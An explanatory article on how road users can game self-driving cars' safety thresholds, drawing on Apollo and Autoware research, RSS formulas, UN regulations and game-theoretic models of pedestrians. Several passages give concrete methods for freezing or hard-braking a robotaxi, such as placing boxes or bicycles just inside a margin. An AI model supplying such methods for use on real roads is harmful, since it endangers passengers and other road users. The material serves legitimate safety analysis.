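# Gaming a self-driving car's safety rules: how known decision thresholds can be exploited by other road users

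## What does it mean to game a self-driving car's safety rule?

A self-driving car's software does all the driving on at least part of a trip, without human supervision. The software follows safety rules, many of which contain a fixed number, and other road users can learn to exploit these rules for their own purposes. Suppose a car stops before a crosswalk whenever it detects a person within five metres of its planned path. Someone who knows this and has no wish to cross stands beside the road, four and a half metres from that path. The car stops and, unless its software makes an exception for people who are only standing there, stays stopped until the person leaves.

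Gaming a safety rule means deliberately triggering it for one's own benefit in a way its designers did not intend. The case above is only slightly idealised. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule much like it in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's code drew a box around a standing pedestrian, computed the shortest distance from the box to the line the car was following, and stopped the car if that distance fell below a set value. The value was so large that someone standing off the road could hold the car at the crosswalk indefinitely. The researchers tested versions 3.0 and 5.0 and confirmed the flaw in 6.0, the latest at the time, so the finding does not describe today's robotaxis. A user tutorial on the Chinese programmers' site CSDN lists Apollo's sideways stopping distance at crosswalks as 5.0, matching the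 five metres in the case above.

Alphabet's Waymo says it gives more than half a million driverless rides a week on surface streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It had opened to the public in 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October, a count that appears to include test sites, and its cars drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

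### How a threshold turns a measurement into a stop

A self-driving car runs several stages of software between sensing a person at the kerb and braking. It uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to detect objects, sort them into types such as pedestrian or bicycle, and track them. Prediction software then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses this information to choose the car's speed and path. Wan and colleagues divide the planner into three layers: the first selects the route, the second makes decisions such as driving on, stopping or changing lane, and the third turns each decision into an exact trajectory.

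A decision threshold is a fixed value, such as a distance or a time, at which the car changes its action. These thresholds are mainly in the middle layer, but some cars also have a cruder one below it. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) describes a low-level safety system that halts the vehicle if lidar detects any obstruction within a short distance, regardless of the planner's output.

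Most thresholds depend on more than distance. Autoware is another open-source driving system, and Autoware Foundation's *Crosswalk* documents how its planner decides whether to yield (slow or stop so that another road user goes first). The planner compares how long the car and the pedestrian would each take to reach the point where their paths cross. If the times are far apart, one will have passed before the other arrives, so the car drives on. If they are close, the planner inserts a stop. In the documentation's example, the car keeps going only if it would arrive more than 4 seconds before the pedestrian or more than 13 seconds after, so it would stop for a pedestrian due 3 seconds after it but not for one due 5 seconds after it.

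The pedestrian controls one of those two times by walking faster or slower. Because the planner works from predictions, the pedestrian can affect its decision without entering the road. *Crosswalk design* describes an older Autoware design in which the car stopped if a pedestrian or cyclist was in the stop area or was predicted to be there within three seconds, so a person could make the car stop just by appearing about to cross.

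An earlier edition of Autoware Foundation's *Crosswalk* describes a timeout after which the car drives on, because it would otherwise yield "forever" to a person who just stands near the crosswalk. With the example values given there, the car waits three seconds for someone standing a metre from the crosswalk, and the wait falls to zero at five metres. Under that rule, the car would wait a fraction of a second for the person in the opening example.

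People can also exploit the conditions on a rule's exceptions. At intersections with stop signs, Apollo kept a list of road users who had arrived earlier and waited for each to leave. It included a timeout in case one of them never moved, but the timeout worked only when the list held a single vehicle or bicycle. In a simulator, Wan and colleagues parked two riderless bicycles off the road, and the car waited at the stop line permanently.

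All of these are lines of hand-written code. In 2022, Wan and colleagues regarded planners trained from data as still experimental. A trained planner may contain no explicit threshold, but if it stops the car at about the same distance every time, it has a threshold in practice, and anyone can find it by watching.

### What the stopping distance adds

A threshold settles when braking begins. Where the car comes to rest is a matter of mechanics. The stopping distance, meaning the distance covered between the appearance of a hazard and standstill, is

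d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed, t is the time it takes to respond and a is the rate at which it then slows. The first term covers the response and the second the braking. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, with a response of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the car travels about 5.6 metres before the brakes act and 12.3 metres while they do, 17.9 metres in all. Since the braking term grows with the square of the speed, the same car needs 26.2 metres at 50 km/h and only 11.1 metres at 30 km/h.

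This stopping distance is measured along the road ahead of the car, whereas the five metres in the opening example are sideways from its path. Both matter to someone who wants to force a stop, because the sideways threshold determines whether the car reacts to them at all, and the stopping distance determines whether it can stop in time.

If the car is again travelling at 40 km/h, a person who steps out 60 metres ahead can make it stop with braking of about 1.1 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. At 20 metres the car has to brake hard but can still stop. At 10 metres it uses up more than half the gap before the brakes act and hits the person at about 32 km/h. At 5 metres it hits them at the full 40 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² instead of 5 would reduce the minimum stopping distance from 17.9 to 13.3 metres. Quicker software would also reduce it, but neither improvement would eliminate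 it. The car can react only once its sensors can detect the hazard, so a parked van that hides a person at first reduces the distance left for stopping.

A car can't always stop for people, because some will step out inside its stopping distance. Some software allows for this. Autoware, for example, has an optional setting that cancels a planned stop at a crosswalk if even strong braking could not achieve it. Anyone who takes "the car stops for people" as a guarantee and steps out too close to the car has misread the rule and may be hit.

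The same formula applies to human drivers, but with worse values for reaction time and braking. *19.6.1 Pedestrian Crossings Principles*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), calls for sight lines long enough for vehicles to stop for people crossing, and longer ones at higher speeds. The usual US design value for stopping distance at 25 mph (about 40 km/h) is 155 feet (47 metres), according to a table that the equipment maker Carmanah reproduces from the national association of highway officials. Most drivers can stop in a much shorter distance, because the design value allows for slow reactions and gentle braking. But a pedestrian 30 metres ahead of an ordinary car cannot tell whether its driver is alert or looking at a phone. If the car brakes the same way every time, the pedestrian has much less doubt about whether it will stop, and so much less reason to wait.

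### What people want from the car

The most common aim, and probably the mildest, is to take priority by crossing or merging ahead of a car that would otherwise have gone first. Wan and colleagues mention reports from Waymo, Volvo and Uber that human drivers had "bullied" their vehicles, for example by passing in front of a Waymo car that was too cautious to pull away from a stop sign. The person gains a few seconds, and the car continues after a similarly short delay to its passengers.

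Blocking means holding the car in place to delay it, which can take as little as two cardboard boxes beside the lane. Apollo 5.0 treated every stationary object as though it reached 0.4 metres further into the lane than it did. If a box stood just outside each edge of a 2.7-metre urban lane, the code subtracted 0.8 metres, leaving 1.9 metres for a car with a default width of 2.11 metres. The planner therefore treated the empty lane as blocked, and on a single-lane road the car stopped permanently. Autoware's margin was larger, at 1.2 metres, so the boxes could stand well clear of the lane. When Wan and colleagues ran that case in a simulator, the car halted about ten metres short of the boxes and had not moved half an hour later.

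Other people may want to divert the car or make it behave erratically. When Apollo checked whether a neighbouring lane was free, it used a sideways margin so wide that it also counted a vehicle following behind in the car's own lane. A driver who tailgated the car while keeping to one side could stop it from changing lanes until it missed its turn and had to find another route. In another case, a pedestrian walking away from a crosswalk at a carefully chosen angle still counted as approaching it. By timing the change of angle, the pedestrian could make the car brake at full force, which is worse than a short delay because the vehicle behind may not stop in time.

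In these demonstrations, researchers tested open-source software, mostly in simulation, and could read its source code. The results show that a cautious rule can have such consequences, but not how often people would try to exploit one.

### How people come to know the rule

A person can learn a rule from published code, technical documentation or a formula in a paper. Apollo and Autoware publish their logic, including the names of the settings and often their values. These sources can give exact details, which matter most for blocking, because a person is unlikely to guess that it takes two bicycles rather than one to defeat a timeout. Published information can also be out of date, since a company may change a value while the old document stays online.

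Road users can learn a car's safety rule by watching it, without reading any document. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* begins with the residents of Rome, who cross calmly through traffic that terrifies tourists because they have learned how the city's drivers behave. Residents of a city with robotaxis can learn the same way, and it may be easier if the whole fleet runs the same software, because what one car does is good evidence of what the next will do. Their knowledge will be approximate. They will know that the car stops for someone at the kerb, and perhaps that it creeps forward after a while, but not whether the limit is four metres or five.

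Even someone who has never read about self-driving cars or encountered one may hold the general belief that they will always stop. Millard-Ball (2018) based his prediction on this belief in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, using game theory to argue that pedestrians will be able to act "with impunity" because such cars will avoid risk. The Register (2016), reporting his argument, described crossing the street as a game of chicken, in which each side would rather the other gave way. It added that people will either know beforehand that automated cars defer to them or find out when they meet one.

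Believing that the car always stops is enough to let a person take priority, provided that the belief is true and the person leaves enough room. But the belief includes no distances, so a pedestrian who holds it has no reason to think about 17.9 metres, and may try the same thing with a human driver whose car looks similar. Someone who has watched the cars for months is likely to judge the gap better. More exact knowledge can therefore make gaming more effective and safer for the person who tries it.

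### Rights of way, accidents and hacking

A pedestrian can make a self-driving car stop without gaming its safety rule. Someone who steps onto a crosswalk with the right of way, expecting the car to yield, is using the rule as its designers intended. Daly City's *Pedestrian Safety* explains that drivers in California must yield to blind pedestrians who carry a white cane or use a guide dog. A blind person who relies on a self-driving car to do so is claiming what the law already gives them. But someone who walks back and forth across the same crosswalk all afternoon to keep the car from passing is gaming the rule. Each crossing involves the same movements as an ordinary one and differs only in purpose. The problem is hard in large part because no sensor measures purpose.

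Someone who leaves two bicycles near a stop sign and goes shopping isn't gaming the car's safety rule. Wan and colleagues point out that the behaviour they provoked in the car can also arise without anyone intending it, in which case it is an ordinary reliability problem. Intent makes the problem worse because a person can choose where and when to cause it, for example on the road outside a fire station.

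Hacking a car means altering its software, gaining unauthorized access to it or sending false signals to its sensors, so that the car acts on instructions or data it should never have received. In gaming, by contrast, the object is really there and the code runs as its programmers wrote it, including any mistakes they made. The attackers Wan and colleagues considered used only common things such as boxes, bicycles, other cars and their own bodies. They never touched the vehicle's systems, so encryption and passwords would not stop them.

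## Which driving rules are public, and how exact are they?

A person who wants to game a self-driving car has to know roughly what makes it brake, and some of that information is public. Engineers, regulators and companies have published rules ranging from complete formulas to one-line principles. Documents that cover more kinds of car are generally less exact.

### A formula for the following distance

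Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted to turn tort law's duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming others, into mathematics that engineers can check. They started from five common-sense rules, the simplest of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

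Consider one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may even be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes less sharply. To be sure of stopping in time it needs a gap of at least

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate while responding, b₁ is the least it will brake afterwards, and b₂ is the front car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

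Suppose both cars are travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. Before braking, the rear car covers up to 7 metres, plus 0.25 metres from accelerating, and reaches up to 15 m/s. It then needs up to another 28.1 metres to stop, while the front car can stop in as little as 12.25 metres. The gap between them must therefore be at least 23.1 metres, or about 1.7 seconds of driving.

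These values are only illustrative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the real ones, because the values determine how cautiously the car drives. If the formula assumed unlimited braking by the car in front, the rear car would have to treat that car as stationary and keep 35.4 metres away. If only the rear car's assumed braking changed, from 4 to 6 m/s², it would need just 13.8 metres. A person who has the formula but not the values therefore can't tell whether a particular car keeps 14 metres or 35. The formula also gives only the minimum distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues meant their formulas for extreme cases and hoped that a comfortable driving style would rarely come near those limits.

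### What the car does after a cut-in

A car 4.5 metres long fits into a gap of 23.1 metres with about nine metres to spare at each end. A driver following RSS with the same values would wait for a gap of about 51 metres, to leave 23.1 metres both in front and behind, but a driver who ignores RSS could take the shorter gap.

Under RSS, two cars are in a dangerous situation only when they are too close both lengthways and sideways. In a typical cut-in, the cars are already too close lengthways, and the danger begins when they also become too close sideways. The car cutting in then has the first duty to respond and must stop drifting across. The self-driving car only has to avoid moving sideways towards it.

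If the intruder keeps coming, another rule requires the self-driving car to brake, steer away or do both to restore a safe distance, as long as it can do so without causing another accident. The intruder therefore gets the space even though RSS assigns it the blame.

Each cut-in delays the passengers only slightly. If a car cuts in at 14 m/s, nine metres ahead of the self-driving car, the self-driving car has to drop back about 14 metres, which delays it by one second. A faster entry delays it even less, since the formula requires a gap of only 17.3 metres behind a car doing 17 m/s. On a busy road with many such drivers, the delays add up. Anyone can calculate these delays for a car that follows RSS with known values, but no one can tell from the formulas which cars do.

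### People on foot and hidden areas

RSS treats pedestrians in much the same way, but with smaller numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a person standing in a residential road who might accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow to a stop at the same rate. That person would cover 25 centimetres while speeding up and 25 while slowing down, so the car must be able to stay at least half a metre from where the person was standing. Apollo's crosswalk rule uses five metres, so it would stop a car for someone nine or ten times further away.

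The paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres for a person running at 10 km/h, but the same calculation with the same values gives about 5 metres. Published numbers can be wrong, and a pedestrian who trusted one could not notice the error from the kerb.

Pedestrians have priority on residential streets, and cars have it on roads with a sidewalk. At a signalled crossing, priority depends on the light, so a car with a green light may pass a waiting pedestrian at normal speed. But in RSS right of way is "given, not taken", so a car that is still far enough away must brake if the pedestrian steps out on red.

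With the values used above, "far enough" for a car at 14 m/s means 35.4 metres. A pedestrian who knows this can walk out on red 40 metres ahead of the car and expect it to yield. At 25 metres, the car would not be responsible for a collision, but it would still have to avoid one if it could. Braking at 8 m/s² would be enough to do so.

Hidden areas pose the opposite problem, because a car that prepared for every person who might be behind a parked van would have to drive very slowly. If the point where someone might emerge were only ten metres ahead, the same values would limit the car to about 23 km/h. RSS avoids this by letting the car assume that hidden road users move at reasonable speeds, with limits that depend on the place and who has priority. For instance, it may assume that a child behind a parked car will not dash out. The ordinary rules apply once the child comes into view, but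 by then the car may be too close to stop, so this is where it is most dangerous to believe that a self-driving car always stops.

### The UN's lane-keeping regulation

Unlike RSS, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets binding values. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a lane once the driver switches them on. They operate at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver must take over on request, so the regulation does not describe a robotaxi in a city.

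At speeds up to 60 km/h, the minimum gap to the vehicle in front is the car's speed multiplied by a time that grows with speed. The time is 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h (a gap of 2.0 metres), 1.3 seconds at 30 km/h (10.8 metres), 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h (20.8 metres) and 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h (26.7 metres). Buses and lorries must keep a larger gap, up to 40 metres at 60 km/h. Above 60 km/h, national rules apply. At the speed in the RSS example, the regulation requires about 21 metres, which is also enough room for another car to fit in.

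When another driver cuts in, the car must restore its gap at the next opportunity, but without braking harshly unless there is an emergency. A driver who cuts in at a sensible distance can therefore expect the car to fall back gently.

The regulation also defines which cut-ins the car must be able to survive. It uses the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the difference in speed. The car must avoid a crash if, at the moment of intrusion, this time exceeds

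v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in m/s. This is the stopping-distance formula in another form. A car that responds in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a distance of 0.35v + v²/12 to lose its excess speed, and dividing by v gives the expression above.

If the automated car is doing 50 km/h and a car doing 30 km/h moves in front of it, the speed difference is 5.6 m/s, the minimum time is 0.81 seconds, and the corresponding gap is 4.5 metres. With a difference of 40 km/h, the gap is 14.2 metres. The duty to avoid a crash applies only if the slower car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. Outside these conditions, the automated car must still try to reduce the harm, but the regulation does not require it to avoid the crash. A driver who used the formula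 to plan a cut-in would risk a crash if the automated car fell even slightly short of its legal minimum performance.

Its rule for lane changes can be exploited in a different way, because a driver who does not want the automated car in front can stop it from moving over by closing the gap. The car should not force a vehicle approaching in the next lane to brake harder than 3 m/s² or come closer than one second's travel. If the car is doing 100 km/h and the other vehicle 130, it needs a gap of about 43 metres, or 51 if its sensors have not had a clear view of the other vehicle for a full second.

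These figures come from the version that took effect in January 2023. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Countries have since amended the text. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) records changes to terminology and tighter limits on lane changes, and GlobalAutoRegs expects a vote on further supplements in March 2027. Outsiders already use the published gaps; for example, Alms et al. turned them into an equation for simulating traffic.

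### The global regulation of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. There are two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, because countries belong to two different agreements on vehicle rules.

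UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. But according to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, member countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation has no direct effect on drivers or manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that each country must either adopt all or part of it into national law or give written reasons for not doing so.

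The new rules cover far more than lane keeping, and are much less exact. A manufacturer must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the benchmark as a competent and careful human driver, and notes that the rules prescribe no fixed test procedures. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe drafts that rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

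That approach suits a technology that changes quickly, and it happens to reveal little about how a car will behave. Nobody can use "as safe as a careful driver" to work out where a car will stop, but outsiders also have no known distance to check the car against. Lane-keeping systems may also move in this direction, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt from Regulation No. 157 any system already approved under the new regulation.

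The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles are similar. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires "appropriate distances" from other road users without specifying them, though it does give a few other figures. In the 2022 text, a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers should normally keep its combined acceleration, including braking, within 2.4 m/s². At that rate, a shuttle bus travelling at 40 km/h needs about 26 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels while responding. The bus is allowed to brake harder in an emergency, so a pedestrian who steps out closer than that may still make it stop, but the harder braking puts standing passengers at risk.

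### Assumptions without numbers

Every rule described so far depends on assumptions about other people, such as how hard a driver will brake or how fast a pedestrian might run. The engineering association IEEE has a standard for these assumptions, IEEE 2846. It is dated April 2022 and is for sale, according to *WG*, the web page of the group that wrote it.

The standard lists what a car's safety software must take into account in common situations. For a car driving behind another, this is the other vehicle's maximum braking. For a pedestrian crossing the road, it includes the person's maximum speed, response time and how quickly they can change direction. The standard expresses all of these as symbols, without numerical values. In a presentation of the standard, IEEE (2022) could cite only two numerical assumptions of this kind in existing regulation. The UN treats braking above 5 m/s² as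 an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule lets a car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using the German figure instead of 8 m/s² in the RSS example raises the gap from 23.1 to 25.6 metres.

The choice of assumed speed matters more for pedestrians. The working group's review of 30 technical documents found a top walking speed of 1.8 m/s in a laboratory, a top speed of 4.6 m/s among jaywalkers at intersections, and a running speed of 12.4 m/s. Ignoring the time needed to get going, a person standing 4.5 metres from the car's path would reach it in 2.5 seconds at 1.8 m/s, while a car doing 14 m/s travelled 35 metres. At 4.6 m/s, the person would reach it in about one second, while the car travelled about 14 metres. If the car is between 14 and 35 metres away, the assumed speed therefore determines whether the person is a reason to slow down.

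Someone trying to exploit the car would want to know this value, but the standard leaves it to the manufacturer. A companion guide from IEEE (2024) describes methods for choosing values that suit a given situation and updating them as it changes. A manufacturer that follows the guide may therefore use assumptions that change from moment to moment, which are harder to work out by watching from the roadside than a fixed number.

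### Source code, company secrets and trained planners

Open-source driving software such as Apollo and Autoware is more exact than any regulation because its code includes the thresholds along with their exceptions and timeouts. But the published values are default settings. A company that builds a car on this software can change them without telling anyone, so they may not match the values in a particular car.

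Outsiders can learn much less about a Waymo robotaxi's driving rules. Regulation No. 157 concerns systems that a driver switches on, and the global rules and IEEE 2846 don't specify a stopping distance. Waymo's ride counts show how common its cars are, but not how close a person must come before a car stops. Even if a company said its cars were careful around pedestrians, that would only strengthen the general belief that they yield.

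Companies have to document more for regulators. The European Commission requires an application for approval to describe the system's specifications in normal and emergency operation and how the manufacturer arrives at its driving logic. The manufacturer must also give an operating manual to owners, operators and authorities, but does not have to give one to pedestrians.

A planner trained from data need not follow any rule that someone could publish, but a car that uses one can still apply fixed thresholds in a separate safety check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed that the car learn its driving style through reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, while the RSS formulas limit the commands it can give. IEEE describes a similar arrangement, in which one component plans the car's path and another checks the plan against the safety assumptions.

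A person at the roadside would normally encounter the car's trained behaviour, which may vary with the traffic, and would reach the fixed limit only by acting aggressively towards the car. Someone who knew the formula would therefore know the minimum the car must do, but not what it usually does.

The standards and rules of 2025 and 2026 allow both designs. According to IEEE, the 2025 amendment to IEEE 2846 still concerns assumptions for explicit safety models. The UN's safety case is about results and can in principle rest on a trained planner. Regulation No. 157 applies its minimum gaps to lane-keeping systems however their software was developed. Fixed thresholds are therefore likely to remain in many cars for some time, if only as a backstop, though these documents don't show how many robotaxis have such a backstop.

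The table sets out what each published rule offers someone who wants to exploit it.

| Rule | Who published it | Exact value or principle | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS following distance | Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | Exact formula with open values; 23.1 m at 14 m/s in the example | Estimate the gap and cut in |
| RSS priority for pedestrians | Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | Principle backed by a formula | Step out early enough that the car must brake |
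| Regulation No. 157, following gap | United Nations | Exact; 20.8 m at 50 km/h | Slip into the gap and expect the car to fall back gently |
| Regulation No. 157, cut-ins | United Nations | Exact; time to collision above v/12 + 0.35 s | Work out the tightest cut-in the car must survive |
| Regulation No. 157, lane changes | United Nations | Exact limits on braking and spacing | Close up to keep the car out of the lane |
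| Global regulation of 2026 | United Nations | Principle; as safe as a competent and careful driver | Expect caution, but no particular distance |
| IEEE 2846 | IEEE | List of assumptions without values | Learn which quantities matter to the car |
| Apollo and Autoware settings | Baidu and the Autoware Foundation | Exact defaults; 5 m sideways at Apollo's crosswalks | Stand or place an object just inside the margin |
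| Company statements about careful driving | Robotaxi companies | Principle | Guess that the car will yield, without knowing where |

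## Why would a known stopping rule change how people behave?

Someone who crosses in front of a moving car saves a few seconds but risks a collision. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball calls this decision an "implicit, instantaneous probability calculation". A pedestrian who knows the car's stopping rule will estimate the probability of a collision differently.

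### One person's choice

Suppose a pedestrian expects a collision with probability p, counts its cost as C seconds and would save T seconds by going now. Crossing is worthwhile if

pC < T

A person who would save 10 seconds by crossing and counts a collision as a loss of 1,000,000 seconds should cross only if the chance of a collision is below 1 in 100,000.

A million seconds is about eleven and a half days, so this person is not especially careful. Someone who expects to live another forty years has about 1.26 billion seconds left, so if a collision were certain to kill them, their limit would fall to 1 in 126 million. The limit depends on speed, because slower cars kill less often. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) uses World Health Organization figures from 2004, in which a collision kills about one time in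 ten at 30 km/h, half the time at 45 km/h and almost always at 70 km/h. Counting only deaths, the person with forty years left would have a limit of about 1 in 13 million at 30 km/h and 1 in 63 million at 45 km/h.

Few human drivers deserve that much trust. Suppose one driver in 1,000 is looking at a phone and would hit anyone who stepped out. That risk is 100 times even the less careful person's limit of 1 in 100,000, so that person waits. If the same person believes that a self-driving car fails to stop only once in a million times, the risk is a tenth of the limit and the person crosses. The street, the time saved and the possible injury are the same in both cases.

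The p in this calculation, the chance that the car fails to stop, is the pedestrian's own estimate, and its accuracy depends on its source. A published rule may give the distance at which the car should stop, but not how often it fails to. Watching the cars reveals failures only if they are fairly common. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, an observer would have to see about 300,000 stops in a row without a failure. The general belief that self-driving cars always stop is the weakest evidence, since it requires no observations, but it gives people the strongest reason to step out because it sets p at zero.

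### Chicken with a human driver

So far the car's behaviour has been fixed. A human driver also chooses, and each side's best choice depends on the other's. Both would rather go first, and both lose most if neither gives way, so the encounter is a game of Chicken. Suppose that a side loses 5 seconds by waiting and nothing by going first, and that a collision is as bad for each side as losing U seconds.

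| | Driver waits | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | Each loses 5 s | Pedestrian loses 5 s |
| Pedestrian goes | Driver loses 5 s | Each loses U |

If one side goes and the other waits, neither would gain by changing its choice alone, an outcome game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. This game has two of them, one for each side going first, and the players' incentives don't favour either. Custom can settle who goes first. According to Scientific American, crossing is riskier where pedestrians normally wait, which makes waiting even more sensible.

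In another equilibrium, both sides choose at random. A pedestrian who waits always loses 5 seconds. If a collision is as bad as losing U seconds and the driver goes with probability q, a pedestrian who goes loses qU seconds on average. The two losses are equal when q = 5/U. The driver faces the same losses, so the pedestrian also goes with probability 5/U, and they collide in (5/U)² of encounters. If U is 100 seconds, each side goes one time in 20 and they collide in 1 of 400 encounters. If U is 1,000,000 seconds, each goes one time in 200,000 and they collide about once in 40 billion encounters.

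The higher value is more realistic, but with it both sides nearly always wait, so a single round of the game ends with them still facing each other. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) uses a version with repeated moves. Soni and Fox set U at 100 seconds for their car. They found that 3 seconds best fitted the pedestrians in a slow, supervised experiment, though they would expect millions of seconds in real traffic.

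### What changes if the car never drives on

If the car always waits, a pedestrian loses nothing by going and 5 seconds by waiting. The pedestrian therefore always goes, and the car's passengers lose 5 seconds every time.

The pedestrian has a reason to wait only if the car drives on with a probability above 5/U. When U is 1,000,000 seconds, that means more than once in 200,000 encounters. Human drivers can pose that much danger just by being distracted occasionally. This danger is a credible threat, meaning a harmful action that the other side believes may really happen. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, quotes Millard-Ball's conclusion that human drivers "retain the credible threat that they will collide with jaywalking pedestrians".

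The car is at this disadvantage because the pedestrian knows it will wait whatever the pedestrian does, whereas a nervous driver might still go. Caution alone would not have this effect. In the random equilibrium, the pedestrian goes just often enough to leave the driver indifferent between going and waiting, so a driver who fears a collision ten times as much faces a pedestrian who goes a tenth as often, though this odd prediction probably describes real pedestrians poorly.

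### Millard-Ball's argument

Millard-Ball made this case in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, published online in October 2016 and in print in 2018. He began with today's streets, where pedestrians usually give way even when they have the right of way. They have far more to lose than the driver, and they can't be sure the driver is sober and paying attention.

Millard-Ball remarks in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that a good way to win at Chicken is to be a sociopath who would rather die than swerve. No company could sell a car that behaved like that. He told Maclean's that liability gives manufacturers "huge incentives" to err on the side of caution, and Volvo and Google had already said they would accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles. This caution gives pedestrians a reason to act unpredictably, because stepping off the kerb may slow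 the car even where they have no right of way. Cyclists can ride in the middle of the lane instead of in the gutter.

Passengers could do little about this. In *Can pedestrians rule the roads?*, an interview by the mapping company HERE, Millard-Ball said that the pedestrian would probably already be crossing by the time a passenger decided to take control.

Drivers can exploit the same rule. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, expected that if people generally knew how a car avoided crashes, some drivers would "game" it by cutting in front. Millard-Ball also argued that self-driving cars might cut in on each other, since the other car would reliably brake. A company that programmed its cars this way would shorten its customers' trips by delaying everyone else. If all companies did it, the cars would spend much of their time braking for one another, and congestion could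 get worse. He also imagined cars favoring their own make, with a Honda letting another Honda out of a side street but not a Ford. The usual forecast of smoother traffic therefore depends on companies choosing to cooperate, which may not be in their individual interest.

Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians can cross "with impunity" only where sight lines and speeds leave a self-driving car enough room to brake. He told HERE that his model was "certainly not a prediction", because several outcomes were possible.

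### A cyclist at a zebra crossing

Michieli and Badia assign a score to every outcome of a similar encounter, in which a cyclist reaches a zebra crossing as a car approaches. The cyclist can yield, ride across, or dismount and walk. Under the traffic rules in their example, the cyclist has priority only on foot. The car either goes or stops, and the cyclist can tell whether it is self-driving. The cyclist gets 20 for riding across in front of a stopping car, 15 for walking across, between 3 and 8 for yielding, and −500 for a collision while riding.

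When a cyclist meets a human driver, both choose at random whether to go or yield in the equilibrium that Michieli and Badia use for their simulations. The driver goes with probability 7/261 (2.7%), which makes riding and yielding equally good for the cyclist. The cyclist rides with probability 14/221 (6.3%). They therefore collide in about 1 of 590 encounters, far too many for a real crossing. Michieli and Badia chose the scores for each outcome themselves and acknowledge that other values would give different results.

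In Michieli and Badia's model, the cyclist always rides and the self-driving car always stops. The collision rate therefore falls as the share of self-driving cars rises, but cyclists also take a priority that the rules give only to pedestrians. Michieli and Badia built this outcome into the scores, which make stopping better for the car whatever the cyclist does, even if the cyclist has already stopped. The model can help work out how people would respond to a car that always stops, but it isn't evidence that real cars will always stop.

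Michieli and Badia then tested a remedy, a fine of 15 points that is always imposed for crossing without waiting. In the revised game the cyclist yields and the car goes, but the fine alone does not explain the change. It lowers the cyclist's score for riding in front of a stopping car from 20 to 5, which is still better than the original 3 for yielding when the car also stops. The cyclist yields because Michieli and Badia also raised that 3 to 15, on the grounds that yielding would now be the correct behaviour. A cyclist who cared only about delay and the fine would still ride in front of a car that was sure to stop.

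Their other model replaces these scores with travel times. A pedestrian needs about 2.7 seconds to cross a lane 3.75 metres wide, and crosses only if the car, braking at 2.5 m/s² if necessary, would take longer than that to arrive. Suppose the car is 20 metres away. A self-driving car doing 30 km/h, with no reaction time, can stop in 13.9 metres, so the pedestrian crosses. A human driver doing 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, would arrive before starting to brake, so the pedestrian waits. Even at 30 km/h, the human driver would arrive about a tenth of a second too soon for the pedestrian to cross.

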